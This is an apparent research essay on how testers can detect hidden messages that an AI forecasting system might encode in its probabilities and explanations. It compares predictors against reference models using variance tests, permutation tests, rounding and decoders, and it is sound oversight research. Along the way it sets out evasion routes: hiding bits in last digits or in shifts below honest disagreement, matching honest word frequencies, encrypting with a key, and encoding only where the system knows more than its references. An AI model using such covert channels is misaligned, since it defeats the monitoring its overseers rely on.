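Two models can have the same error rate but be wrong about different cases. If each is right about 90% of patients, they could disagree on up to 20%. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, call this *predictive multiplicity*. The *Rashomon set* is the group of models that do a task about equally well.

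*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) warns that relying on any single model in medicine gives some patients predictions that depend on the random seed instead of any meaningful pattern in the data. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that companies face the same problem, known as *churn*, when a retrained model changes many individual predictions without becoming more accurate, which disrupts the systems that use them.

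Equally accurate predictors need not give the same answers. If a checked predictor scores exactly as well as its references but differs from them on hundreds of questions, it may just be another member of the Rashomon set.

This research also offers ways to measure the spread on a single case. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) lists several, including how often pairs of models give different labels and the variance and range of their probabilities. Counting different labels is too coarse to detect shifts of a hundredth. Unlike the variance, the range tends to grow as the tester adds models, so a range from three references isn't comparable with one from ten.

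Haghighat and colleagues propose ways to reduce the disagreement, such as finding and correcting models that are biased on a particular group of cases. Similar corrections to the reference predictors might reduce the baseline disagreement, at least on subjects where enough outcomes are known.

### How far apart forecasts are in practice

The studies that compare random seeds don't measure forecasts of real events, and the studies of forecasts mostly compare models from different developers. The forecast studies therefore show how large the baseline disagreement may become when the reference predictors differ in more than their seed.

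Some of the spread comes from random sampling rather than training. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) ran the same forecasting system twice with different random numbers for sampling its text. The system used a small Qwen model that read news articles, wrote out its reasoning five times and reported the median forecast. The two runs differed by 0.06 in probability on average, and 12% of the answers flipped. The average difference is six times the 0.01 shift that could carry a hidden bit. A tester can reduce this noise by averaging many samples or, as with the Explainer in Scientist AI, by fixing the random numbers.

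The closest agreement between models from different developers was in football forecasts. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) had seven models from seven developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup before they were played. The probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win had an average correlation of 0.943 between models.

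We can also estimate the typical gap from their results. They measured accuracy by the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probabilities and what happened, where lower is better. Averaging the seven forecasts improved the score by 0.0047 over a typical single model. For this kind of score, the improvement equals the models' average squared distance from their own mean, so two models typically differed by about six percentage points on each outcome (taking the root mean square, which gives large gaps extra weight).

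For an outcome with a probability of one third, a difference of six percentage points is about 0.27 in log-odds. The spread of 0.2 assumed in the worked example would put two models about 0.28 apart, so it is realistic for this one topic, though it may be optimistic for others. Half the forecasts allowed web search, and their explanations mentioned markets or betting odds far more often than the rest did, so some of the agreement may come from reading the same odds.

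On more varied questions the gaps can be several times larger. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' Brier scores, average biases and error correlations imply that two of them typically differed by 25 to 29 percentage points, again as a root mean square. Their errors were still correlated, at 0.77 on average, and Spiro describes the three models as effectively one oracle with noise.

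Two models' errors can be highly correlated even when their forecasts are far apart. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and since the outcome is the same for both models, it pushes their errors in the same direction. If one model answered 0.2 to every question and another answered 0.6, their errors would be perfectly correlated, although their forecasts always differed by 40 percentage points. A baseline for detecting encodings therefore has to record the gaps between forecasts.

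Gaps of 27 points would make the check very weak. Near even odds, a gap that size is about 1.1 in log-odds. This corresponds to a spread of nearly 0.8 for each model, four times the spread in the worked example. The number of answers a warden needs grows with about the fourth power of the spread, so the 6,000 answers in that example would become roughly 1.5 million. However, these gaps came from older models, and reference predictors that share the checked predictor's recipe should be much closer to it.

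### Separate baselines for each topic

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested four Claude models and two Qwen models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On questions that resolved after mid-2025, the four Claude models' Brier scores all fell between 0.183 and 0.192. A single model's scores varied much more between topics. Claude Opus 4.1, for instance, scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports.

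The newer Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.229 on the same 34 geopolitics questions, even though the two models were only 0.009 apart overall. For their scores to differ that much, the root-mean-square difference between their forecasts on those questions must have been at least 16 percentage points. On weather they scored almost the same, 0.123 and 0.129. A single baseline for all topics would probably be too narrow for geopolitics, where honest models would be flagged, and too wide for topics on which honest models agree closely, where an encoding could go undetected.

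Thirty-four questions is a small sample, but the finding is consistent with the results on rare and common tokens. A tester also can't safely guess which topics will have wide baselines. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had models from seven providers score companies' earnings calls on thirteen measures. It found no significant relationship between the models' disagreement about a call and disagreement among financial analysts and investors. Ambiguous calls should have divided both groups, so this suggests that much of the spread comes from the models themselves.

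Even within one topic, a predictor can know more than another because its training data ends later. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models about 254 questions from Manifold Markets, a forecasting site that uses play money. For the models he could compare, accuracy was 5 to 26 percentage points higher on questions resolved before the end of the model's training data than on questions resolved later. The tester can keep this advantage out of the baseline by giving all the models data up to the same date or by using only questions that resolve after the latest date.

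### Matching numerical precision

Quantization needs the same care because its effects are systematic. Kishino and colleagues measured how 8-bit quantization changed each model's scores on the 10,000 passages, then compared the directions of these changes between models using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions are identical. The similarity averaged 0.98 among Llama 2 models, 0.96 among Mistral models and 0.91 among Llama 3 models, but 0.67 among models picked without regard to family.

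If the checked predictor runs at 16 bits and all its references run at 8 bits, the residuals will probably show a stable pattern across questions. Adding more 8-bit references won't average it away, since each of them has nearly the same shift. An encoding can also produce a stable pattern, so the tester would have to work out whether the pattern came from an encoding or from the difference in precision. Running every model at the same precision avoids this problem.

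Models can easily end up being compared under different settings. Li and colleagues, for example, ran the smaller of two Qwen models at 16 bits and the larger at 4, so the difference between their scores reflects both size and precision. That hardly matters for deciding which model to use, but it does matter when looking for shifts as small as a hundredth.

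## Telling an encoding from noise and from better knowledge

Suppose a tester compares a predictor with four reference predictors. Each model's ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 in log-odds and are independent of the other models' errors. The tested predictor encodes a random-looking message by shifting each answer up or down by 0.05 in log-odds, or about one percentage point near a probability of 0.70.

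The residual combines the checked predictor's error with the error in the references' average. Averaging four answers cuts the variance to a quarter, so without an encoding the residual has a variance of

0.2² × (1 + 1/4) = 0.05.

The encoding adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the variance, a 5% increase. This calculation assumes the models' errors are independent, which is the simplest starting point. Real models share some of their errors, which changes these numbers.

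### How many questions it takes

The tester accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of noticing the encoding if there is one. Without the code, they can only look for extra variance. A variance estimated from n residuals has a standard error of about √(2/n) times its value. To keep false alarms at 5%, the tester sets the threshold 1.645 standard errors above the honest variance. To get 80% power, the encoded variance has to be another 0.842 standard errors above the threshold. The 5% excess therefore has to equal 2.487 standard errors:

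0.05 = 2.487 × √(2/n), so n ≈ 4,950.

Someone who knows the code needs far fewer questions. They know which way the message would move each answer, so they can reverse the sign of the residual wherever the move would be downward. Honest residuals still average zero after this, but encoded ones average 0.05. The average of n residuals has a standard error of √(0.05/n), so

0.05 = 2.487 × √(0.05/n), and n ≈ 124.

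The receiver can read the message, but how much of it depends on how well they know the honest answers. If they also have to estimate those from four reference predictors, each answer they receive gives them at most ½ × log₂(1 + 0.0025/0.05) = ½ × log₂(1.05), or about 0.035 bits. Over 4,950 answers, that is about 170 bits, or roughly 20 characters of plain text. A second copy of the network can compute the honest answers, so it could read all 4,950 bits.

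With smaller shifts, the checked predictor can send more hidden bits before the tester detects the encoding. If it halves its shift, the tester needs about 79,000 questions, and by then the receiver with four references can have read about 710 bits.

### When the baseline is uncertain

These figures assume that the tester knows the honest variance exactly. If they know it only to within 10%, it could be anything from 0.045 to 0.055. The encoded residuals have a variance of 0.0525, which is inside that range, so no number of questions can reveal the encoding.

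Engineers who look for weak signals call this limit the *SNR wall* (SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio). *BCI-Walls* (2022) applies it to brain-computer interfaces, where the signal is the electrical activity that a person controls consciously. If the noise variance could be anything from 1/ρ to ρ times its nominal value, the wall is at

SNR = ρ − 1/ρ.

The formula describes the worst case, where the true noise is at the bottom of its range and the noise and signal together have to exceed the loudest noise that could occur without a signal. As the signal weakens towards the wall, the number of samples needed to detect it goes to infinity.

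With ρ = 1.1, the wall is at 0.19, so an encoding would have to add 19% to the residual's variance before a tester could be sure of it. That takes a shift of about 0.1 in log-odds, or two percentage points for a probability near 0.70. To detect a 5% excess at all, the tester has to know the honest variance to within about 2.5%.

The references can supply part of that knowledge, because the spread among their four answers shows how hard each question is. Estimating the baseline from the same questions raises the number needed from 4,950 to about 6,600. But this works only if the checked predictor's honest errors are as large as the references' errors, again to within about 2.5%. A difference in numerical precision or an unstable training run could easily make that assumption false.

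### Messages in the last digits

A predictor that reports four decimal places can hide a message in the last two. If the honest answer is 0.7034 and the message is "81", it reports 0.7081, the nearest number with that ending. This changes each answer by at most 0.005 and conveys about 6.6 bits. The receiver can read the message from the last two digits without estimating the honest answer.

These changes are far smaller than the baseline disagreement between predictors. Near 0.70, the typical change is about 0.014 in log-odds and adds less than 0.4% to the residual's variance. Even if the tester knew the baseline perfectly, they would need about 870,000 questions to detect the encoding, and the answers could carry nearly six million hidden bits. Inspecting the digits themselves wouldn't help, because a scrambled message makes them look as random as the digits of an honest prediction.

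Rounding is a simple way to remove such messages. Ordinary code outside the predictor can round 0.7081 to 0.71, which removes the "81". Users lose almost nothing, since honest predictors in this example already differ by about 0.04 near 0.70. Rounding to the nearest 0.05 would lose about 0.0007 bits of accuracy per answer, while the predictor's ordinary error loses about 0.006 bits. For rare events, rounding the log-odds is better, because rounding a probability of 0.004 to zero would make a small risk look impossible. The tester can still run the comparison on the unrounded numbers.

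A small channel remains if the receiver can compute the honest answer. If that answer is 0.7249 and the code rounds to the nearest 0.05, raising it by 0.0002 changes the released number from 0.70 to 0.75. But shifts this small only work when the honest answer is very close to a rounding boundary. Shifts of up to 0.0005 can work for about 2% of answers.

### Residuals that depend on irrelevant facts

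With a good guess about the message, the tester needs only 124 questions instead of 4,950. A hidden message would probably be about something the predictor has seen that is irrelevant to the question, such as who is asking or whether the question looks like a test. The tester can check whether the residuals depend on facts like these.

The cleanest way is to assign the fact by a coin toss. For each question about chip exports, for example, the tester tells all five models that the person asking lives in Oslo or in Lima, adding the same line to each model's context. If the checked predictor always moves its answers up for Oslo and down for Lima, about 124 questions are enough. If its moves match the city only 60% of the time, because the message is mostly about other things, the average effect falls to a fifth and the tester needs about 3,100 questions.

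A *permutation test* then shows whether the difference could be chance. The tester shuffles the city labels many times and counts how often the shuffled labels produce a difference as large as the real one. This doesn't require knowing the honest variance, so the SNR wall doesn't apply. A difference that is unlikely to be chance still doesn't prove that anyone is sending a message, since an honest model may have its own odd response to a city name. The tester can see how common such responses are by treating each reference in turn as the checked predictor.

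The tester can't assign some facts, such as the day a real user asked a question. Suppose economists ask most of their questions on Mondays and the checked predictor has better economic data. Its residuals will differ on Mondays even if it isn't encoding the day. The tester therefore needs a test of *conditional independence*, which checks whether the residuals still depend on the day after accounting for the content of the question.

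*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that no such test works in general when the variable being adjusted for is continuous. Any test that keeps its false-alarm rate at 5% in every case with no real dependence will detect any given real dependence at most 5% of the time. The tester therefore has to assume something about how the residual and the fact relate to the question. The result doesn't apply if the tester already knows how likely the fact is for each question, as when a coin toss determines the fact.

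For facts that the tester can't assign, Shah and Peters offer a test with fairly mild assumptions:

1. Fit a model that predicts the residual from the features of the question, and keep what it fails to predict.
2. Do the same for the irrelevant fact.
3. Multiply the two leftovers for each question, average the products and divide by the standard error.

If there is no dependence, the result approximately follows a standard normal distribution. In the Monday example, both models would account for the effect of economic questions, so the leftovers would no longer be correlated. The two models can be fairly rough, as long as the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n.

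This test measures only average shifts, so it would miss an encoding that made the shifts larger on Mondays without favouring a direction. Testing for every kind of dependence risks false positives, though. Shah and Peters give an example in which two quantities are unrelated once a third is known, but the third makes both more variable. The residuals then tend to be large at the same time, so a broader test is likely to give a false positive. Hard topics could easily make predictors more variable in this way.

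### Training a decoder

A tester without a particular code in mind can train a *decoder*, a model meant to recover something the checked predictor saw, with the questions and residuals as its input. The tester measures the decoder's success on questions outside its training set, because a flexible decoder can fit pure noise by memorising it.

In the worked example, even a perfect decoder would guess the direction of a single shift correctly only 59% of the time. It would take about 195 fresh answers to distinguish that accuracy from chance, which is 50%. But if 100 answers all carried the same bit, a decoder that combined them would be right almost 99% of the time.

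A decoder's failure is harder to interpret, as experiments by Anwar and colleagues on written reasoning suggest. They trained a model to track coin flips using "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, then gave the text to models that didn't know the code. Those models extracted more of the information when they were allowed to reason more. In another experiment, a simple cipher scrambled the words but not the numerals. An outside model became much worse at noticing remarks about being evaluated, but it could still use the text to answer maths problems, so a test using only maths problems would have missed the encoding.

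Residuals are likely to pose the same difficulty, so a decoder's failure is evidence only against messages that it was trained to find and is capable of detecting. If the predictor encrypts its message with a secret key, a decoder without the key will probably learn nothing.

A variation based on Anwar and colleagues' measure is to give the answers to both a second copy of the checked predictor and a similar model from another training run, then compare how much each can extract. A copy is a natural receiver, so it may already have the key. But the measure captures only effects that appear during the test, so a copy that saved the message for later would appear to extract no more than the other model.

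### Tests of whether two models are the same

A *two-sample test* checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used one to find out whether companies that sell access to open language models were running the published versions.

They collected text from the published model and from the company's service, and compared the two samples using the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD:

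MMD = (average similarity within sample A) + (average similarity within sample B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B).

If both samples come from the same model, texts from different samples are as similar as texts from the same sample, and the MMD is about zero. Gao and colleagues measured similarity by counting the positions where two texts had the same token or character. With 25 prompts and about ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantization and watermarking. When they applied it to 31 commercial services in the summer of 2024, 11 failed.

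The test is too sensitive to differences between models to use directly on reference predictors. When Gao and colleagues compared 13 language models with each other, the test distinguished every pair 100% of the time, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where its power was about 75%. An honest predictor from another training run would probably fail the test too, given enough samples.

Gao and colleagues compared each service with the published model at two levels of numerical precision and failed it only if it differed from both. A tester could likewise flag a checked predictor only if it differed from all four references. But that rule limits false alarms only if an honest checked predictor would be identical to at least one of the four, and independently trained predictors are very unlikely to be identical.

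Tests of this kind are still useful for confirming that the predictor in use is the one the tester examined. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x" and recorded the log-probabilities of the next token. These numbers vary even between identical requests, partly because the software processes several users' requests together. By averaging ten responses from each model and applying a permutation test, they could still detect a single step of fine-tuning. One step presumably changes a model far less than a new random seed does. Kishino and colleagues report that even 1,000 training steps late in a run change a Pythia model by only 0.01 to 0.05 bits per byte, compared with about 0.1 for a new seed.

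Chauvin and colleagues estimated that running the log-probability test every hour for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

The tester needs to allow for differences that don't come from an encoding. An *equivalence test* does this by assuming that two models differ by more than a set margin, then looking for evidence that they differ by less. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) develops such tests using the MMD. The tester would have to base the margin on the baseline disagreement, and an encoding that kept the total difference below the margin would pass.

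*DiFR* (2025) describes another option, a rank test by Zhu and colleagues. The test draws one response from the model under test and about 100 from a reference model, then finds where the tested model's response ranks among the reference responses. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely.

A tester could adapt this by ranking the checked predictor's answer among those of the four references. Without an encoding, that answer should be the highest or lowest of the five on 40% of questions. The encoding in the worked example raises this to about 41%, which takes roughly 15,000 questions to detect. That is three times as many as the variance test needs, but the tester doesn't have to know how widely honest answers scatter on any question. They still have to assume the checked predictor's honest errors resemble the references' errors.

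Rounded answers are simpler to compare because they can take only a limited number of values. *AgentProv* (2026) uses the MMD on this kind of data to compare which tools AI agents choose. It counts two outputs as similar only if the agents received the same type of prompt and made the same choice. With enough samples, this method detects any difference between the two distributions, so for predictors it would also need a margin for honest disagreement.

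### Many tests and repeated tests

A tester who tries 1,000 possible codes on an honest predictor, each at a 5% false-alarm rate, should expect about 50 false alarms. The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues used it when combining results from three sets of prompts, testing each set at a third of 1%.

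The correction is surprisingly cheap in questions. In the worked example, the requirement grows much more slowly than the number of codes:

| Candidate codes | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 124 |
| 1,000 | about 450 |
| 1 million | about 760 |
| 2¹²⁸, one for every 128-bit key | about 4,000 |

The last row is below the 4,950 questions that the variance test needs, so in principle trying every key would be a more sensitive test than looking for extra variance. But no computer could try that many keys, so a well-scrambled message can stay hidden even when there is enough evidence to detect it.

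Repeating a test over time also makes false alarms more likely. If an honest predictor is tested every week on new questions at a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 93%. Dividing the 5% among the 52 weekly tests keeps the yearly chance at about 5%, but each variance test then needs about 12,400 questions instead of 4,950. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services hourly for more than four months. At a 5% false-alarm rate per test, hourly monitoring would produce about 440 false alarms a year for each service.

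A tester who keeps adding questions until the result looks significant will eventually accuse any honest predictor of hiding an encoding. The tester should fix the number of questions in advance or use a sequential test, which allows for repeated looks at the data. Asking a deterministic predictor the same question again adds no evidence.

### A predictor that knows more

So far, the references have had as much information as the checked predictor. Suppose instead that the checked predictor has extra data, which legitimately shifts its answers up on some questions and down on others, by amounts with a standard deviation of 0.22 in log-odds. This doubles the residual's variance from 0.05 to 0.10, and the variance test would raise a false alarm within about 25 questions. This will probably be the most common kind of false alarm, at least when the reference predictors come from other developers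 or have older data.

Outcomes can help distinguish better knowledge from an encoding, because only better knowledge makes forecasts more accurate. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, illustrate the difference between knowledge and noise with two tosses of a fair coin. Forecasters give the probability of two heads, which is 0.25 without further information. A forecaster who hears the result of the first toss will answer 0.5 after heads and 0 after tails. Another forecaster hears about an unrelated toss, mistakes it for the real one and also answers 0.5 or 0. Over many rounds, both sets of answers have a variance of 0.0625. The informed answers also have a covariance of 0.0625 with the outcome, but the mistaken ones have a covariance of zero.

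A random-looking encoding behaves like the unrelated toss, and so does ordinary random error. Satopää and colleagues define noise as any random variation in a forecast that doesn't correlate with the outcome, so such an encoding counts as noise. Comparing forecasts with outcomes can therefore show that a predictor has better information, but it can't show whether the part of the residual that doesn't help predict the outcome is an encoding or random error.

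Economists have a standard test for whether one forecast adds anything to another. Clements and Harvey (2006), in *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts*, adapted it to probabilities. Applied to this check, it fits

outcome = α + β₁ × (references' average) + β₂ × (checked predictor's answer) + error,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If β₂ is zero, the references' average already contains everything useful in the checked predictor's answers.

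With only four references, however, β₂ shouldn't be zero even for a predictor that knows nothing extra. The references' average has errors of its own, and a fifth honest answer helps to correct them. The best forecast is then the plain average of all five, which gives the checked predictor a weight of 0.20. More generally, if the two weights add up to one and everything is in log-odds, the best weight is

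β₂ = (variance from extra knowledge + 0.01) / (total variance of the residual),

where 0.01 is the variance of the error in the references' average.

| Checked predictor | Best weight |
|---|---|
| No extra knowledge, no encoding | 0.20 |
| No extra knowledge, with encoding | 0.19 |
| Extra knowledge, no encoding | 0.60 |
| Extra knowledge, with encoding | 0.585 |

A tester should therefore compare β₂ with 0.20 rather than zero. For probabilities near 0.50 or 0.70, distinguishing a β₂ of 0.60 from one of 0.20 takes about 1,800 questions with known outcomes. This is feasible, but the outcomes must postdate every model's training data.

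The table also shows that a predictor with both extra knowledge and an encoding can pass. It gets a weight of 0.585, almost as high as the 0.60 of an honest predictor. Telling the two apart would take about 1.4 million resolved questions, and the tester would have to know exactly how much the extra knowledge was worth. A predictor could exploit this by sending messages only on subjects where it has more knowledge than the references.

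A weight above 0.20 can also reflect a fault in the references. Clements and Harvey calculated that when the first forecast leaves out something that affects the outcome, the second can earn a positive weight even if it is based on a variable with no direct effect on the outcome. They also found that making β₁ and β₂ add up to one can wrongly suggest that the second forecast adds something, and that leaving them free is generally more reliable.

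Removing the difference in knowledge may be easier than measuring it. In the bag-of-balls example, adding the second draw to the references' context should move their answers from 0.70 to 0.84, which closes the gap. An encoded deviation would remain, because missing evidence didn't cause it.

Giving the references the same evidence as the checked predictor also makes the other tests more sensitive. The extra evidence doubles the residual's variance, so the encoding adds only 2.5% to it, and the variance test needs about 19,800 questions even with a perfectly known baseline. Once the references have it too, the number falls back to 4,950. The tester first has to find out what evidence the references lack, either from the checked predictor's training records or from its explanations.

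## Comparing explanations

An explanation has far more room for a hidden message than a probability does. Shifting one probability by a hundredth sends one bit. An explanation that lists ten claims can put them in about 3.6 million different orders, so the order alone can carry almost 22 bits. If the predictor picked those ten claims from twenty equally good ones, the selection can carry about 17 more, and each choice between two equally good words adds another bit. None of these choices changes the forecast, and the explanation can still be correct.

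### How much honest explanations differ

People who agree on an answer often disagree about the reason. *LiTEx* (2025) examines this in a task where people decide whether one sentence follows from another and then explain their choice. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), five people judged the same statements twice, once against a text and once against a picture. In 391 cases, someone gave the same answer both times and the two reasons were clear enough to compare. The reason changed in 157 of these cases (40%). That rate is probably higher than usual because the cases come from items where the pattern of disagreement shifted between text and picture.

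Most studies of machine explanations look at *feature attributions*, which are scores for how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six attribution methods, using eight models and four datasets, and found that they often contradict each other. Of the data scientists interviewed, 84% had encountered such contradictions at work. These comparisons apply different methods to the same model, but the proposed check depends more on how explanations vary when the same method is applied to different models.

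Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, retrained image-recognition networks with different seeds, data orders or dropout rates (dropout switches off random parts of a network during training). They then trained a simple classifier to tell which of two networks an attribution came from, and defined

consistency = 1 − 2 × |classifier's accuracy − 0.5|,

so consistency is 100% if the classifier can only guess and zero if it is always right. For networks that look for fluid in chest X-rays, consistency averaged 33%, which means the classifier was right about 83% of the time. For most of the networks that read handwritten digits it was below 7%, although retraining hardly changed how accurately they read the digits. Support vector machines, an older method that depends much less on chance in training, reached 94%. A test that only asks whether two models' explanations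 can be told apart would therefore flag almost any honest neural network.

Two models can make the same prediction and still have different explanations for it. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) reports 93,510 comparisons between models that gave the same predictions, across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of them, the two models' rankings of the features had a correlation below 0.5. Models of the same type agreed much more closely than models of different types, such as a decision-tree model and a linear one. Thackshanaramana also argues that more data won't remove the disagreement between types when features interact, because a linear model can't represent the interaction. A tester should therefore expect a narrower baseline from references that share the checked predictor's architecture.

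Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, ran a similar test on small language models. For each task they fine-tuned 200 copies of a model with different seeds, kept a group of equally accurate copies, and used only texts that the whole group labelled the same way. They then correlated each copy's word-by-word attributions with the average of the others. The correlation was close to 1 when a single name, "John" or "James", determined the label, but about 0.7 when the label depended on "John" being absent. The kind of task affected the correlation most. All the copies started from the same pretrained network, so predictors trained from scratch would presumably differ more.

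Some of the variation comes from the explanation method rather than the model. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates the two sources for SHAP, a popular attribution method that can involve random sampling. Retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP on the same model did, except on two larger datasets, where rerunning SHAP changed them more. The Explainer in Scientist AI could also add variation if it samples its statements, so a tester should collect several explanations from each predictor before attributing a difference to the predictor.

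Unlike attributions, which are scores, a predictor's explanations are text. Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, compared the reasoning that each of six language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote when answering the same question in different languages. They kept only pairs in which both answers were right, and scored each pair's similarity in two ways, by comparing the whole texts and by matching them step by step. Between 52% and 67% of the pairs in the top quarter for whole-text similarity were outside the top quarter for step-by-step similarity. Bilingual readers' judgements of whether the reasoning was equivalent correlated moderately with the step-by-step score (0.37 and 0.44 in two language pairs) and hardly at all with the whole-text score.

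The mismatch between the two scores also appeared when both texts were in English and only the phrasing of the question differed. Sun and colleagues varied the prompt, not the training run, so their figures can't serve as a baseline for reference predictors. But they are a good reason not to compare explanations with a single similarity score, which can be high even when the steps are quite different.

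### Scoring one claim at a time

*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) compares people's explanations at three levels: the answer, the category of reason and the similarity of the text. A tester can compare predictors' explanations in much the same way. The category of reason is the most promising level because it can be turned into numbers.

In Scientist AI, the Predictor already scores the statements in its own explanations. Reference predictors can score the same statements, so there is no need to match sentences between explanations. Each statement then has a residual, just as a forecast does. If a system explained itself in ordinary prose, another model would first have to split the text into claims, and mistakes in the splitting would add noise.

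Suppose the question is whether a central bank will raise interest rates, and the explanation depends on whether inflation stays above 3%.

| Statement | Checked predictor | Reference predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation stays above 3% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Rates rise, if it does | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Rates rise, if it doesn't | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Rates rise, overall | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The overall figure follows from the other three: 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.70 for the checked predictor, and 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.70 for the reference. Comparing only the forecasts would show no difference, but the conditional probabilities differ by 0.81 in log-odds in the first case (0.90 versus 0.80) and by −0.61 in the second (0.40 versus 0.55).

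The difference may well be honest, since the checked predictor may predict that the bank will react more strongly to inflation. The tester therefore needs a separate baseline for claims. Bengio and colleagues argue that a plausible-looking rationale that doesn't support its conclusion must break the rules of probability somewhere, and that training penalises this. That helps against misleading arguments, but a hidden message doesn't have to break those rules, since both columns of the table are consistent.

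Claims also give the tester more data. The variance test in the earlier worked example needed about 4,950 residuals, which 495 explanations would supply if each contained ten claims with independent errors. But claims about the same question will share many of their errors, so the saving will be smaller. The extra probabilities also give the predictor more numbers to hide a message in, so they need rounding as much as the forecast does.

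Scoring the claims can't reveal a message hidden in the choice of claims, because every claim may be true and get the same score from every model. To look for one, the tester can give all the predictors the same list of candidate claims and ask each to pick the most relevant. The tester can again toss a coin to decide whether the context mentions Oslo or Lima, then see whether the checked predictor's picks depend on the city. A message in the order of the claims is easier to remove, since ordinary code can sort them alphabetically and eliminate the 22 bits the order could carry.

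*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter format, in which explanations of every model that a training procedure can produce use the same fixed library of concepts, so explanations from different runs can be compared directly. A fixed library presumably also leaves less room for a hidden code, but it would make anything outside the library harder to explain.

### The probability of the wording

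A tester can also compute the probability of the exact wording under each reference predictor. Summing the log probabilities of the individual words gives a score for the whole text. If the checked predictor picks words to fit a code, some of them should have low probability under the references.

Suppose honest models write "large" 90% of the time and "big" 10% of the time in some context, while the checked predictor uses each half the time, "large" for 0 and "big" for 1. The KL divergence is

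0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

per choice. A tester who knew the honest frequencies exactly and allowed no false alarms would need at least 13 such choices to get the chance of missing the code down to 1%.

Hidden encodings are much harder to detect when the reference is another model. In the data from Kishino and colleagues, a new seed alone accounted for about 100 bits of difference over a passage of average length, and twenty coded choices would add only about 11. To reduce the difference unrelated to coding, the tester could look only at places where one word could replace another without changing the meaning, and compare the relative probabilities of the two words. This would remove much of the difference due to the models' knowledge or choice of content, but not the difference due to style.

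This comparison would not detect a more careful code. The checked predictor could use its scrambled message to choose "large" 90% of the time and "big" 10% of the time, exactly matching the frequencies of an honest predictor while still sending about 0.47 bits per choice. Ordinary probability under the references is therefore almost no evidence that a hidden code is absent, although low probability is still worth investigating.

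### Who benefits from the text

Anwar and colleagues avoid the problem of defining normal wording by looking at what a text lets its readers do. They give the text to a model that may know the code, the suspected receiver, and to a comparison model of similar ability that doesn't. Both models then do a task for which the hidden content would be useful, once with the text and once without it. Let R₁ and R₀ be the receiver's scores with and without the text, and C₁ and C₀ the comparison model's scores. The *steganographic gap* is

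gap = (R₁ − R₀) − (C₁ − C₀).

Suppose the text raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the comparison model's from 55% to 65%. The receiver gains 40 points and the comparison model gains 10, a gap of 30. Dividing this gap by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of 30/40 = 0.75, so three quarters of the receiver's gain was unavailable to the comparison model. The comparison model's 5-point head start doesn't affect the result because each gain is measured from that model's own starting accuracy.

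In theory, each score is the best a model of that kind could achieve. In the experiments, Anwar and colleagues estimated this by prompting the models to answer without further reasoning.

Because current models are not yet good at hiding messages, the researchers planted the codes themselves. In the simplest experiment, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters wrote out its reasoning on maths problems, science questions and coin-flip puzzles. The same model acted as the receiver and read the original text, while the comparison model read a version in which a simple cipher had scrambled some of the words. When the comparison model was also this Qwen model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words scrambled to 1 with every word scrambled.

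The coin-flip model had three versions. One wrote normally, one wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and one used four code words. Each version was the receiver of its own reasoning.

| Code words the receiver uses | Code words the comparison model uses | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

The comparison model lacked two code words in each of the middle rows, but the gaps differ greatly. A model with half of a code can apparently infer much of the rest, so the number of missing code words is a poor measure of how well a message is hidden.

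The most realistic experiment used GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of reasoning in cipher. The model wrote programs with a backdoor that a secret input would open, and the readers had to find the secret in its reasoning. The gap grew with the amount of training. It was smaller when the comparison model was based on GPT-4.1 than on the newer GPT-5. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from the same family may be able to read part of each other's cipher, or that GPT-5's stricter guardrails interfered. If the first explanation is right, a reference that differs from the checked predictor only in its seed could understate the gap.

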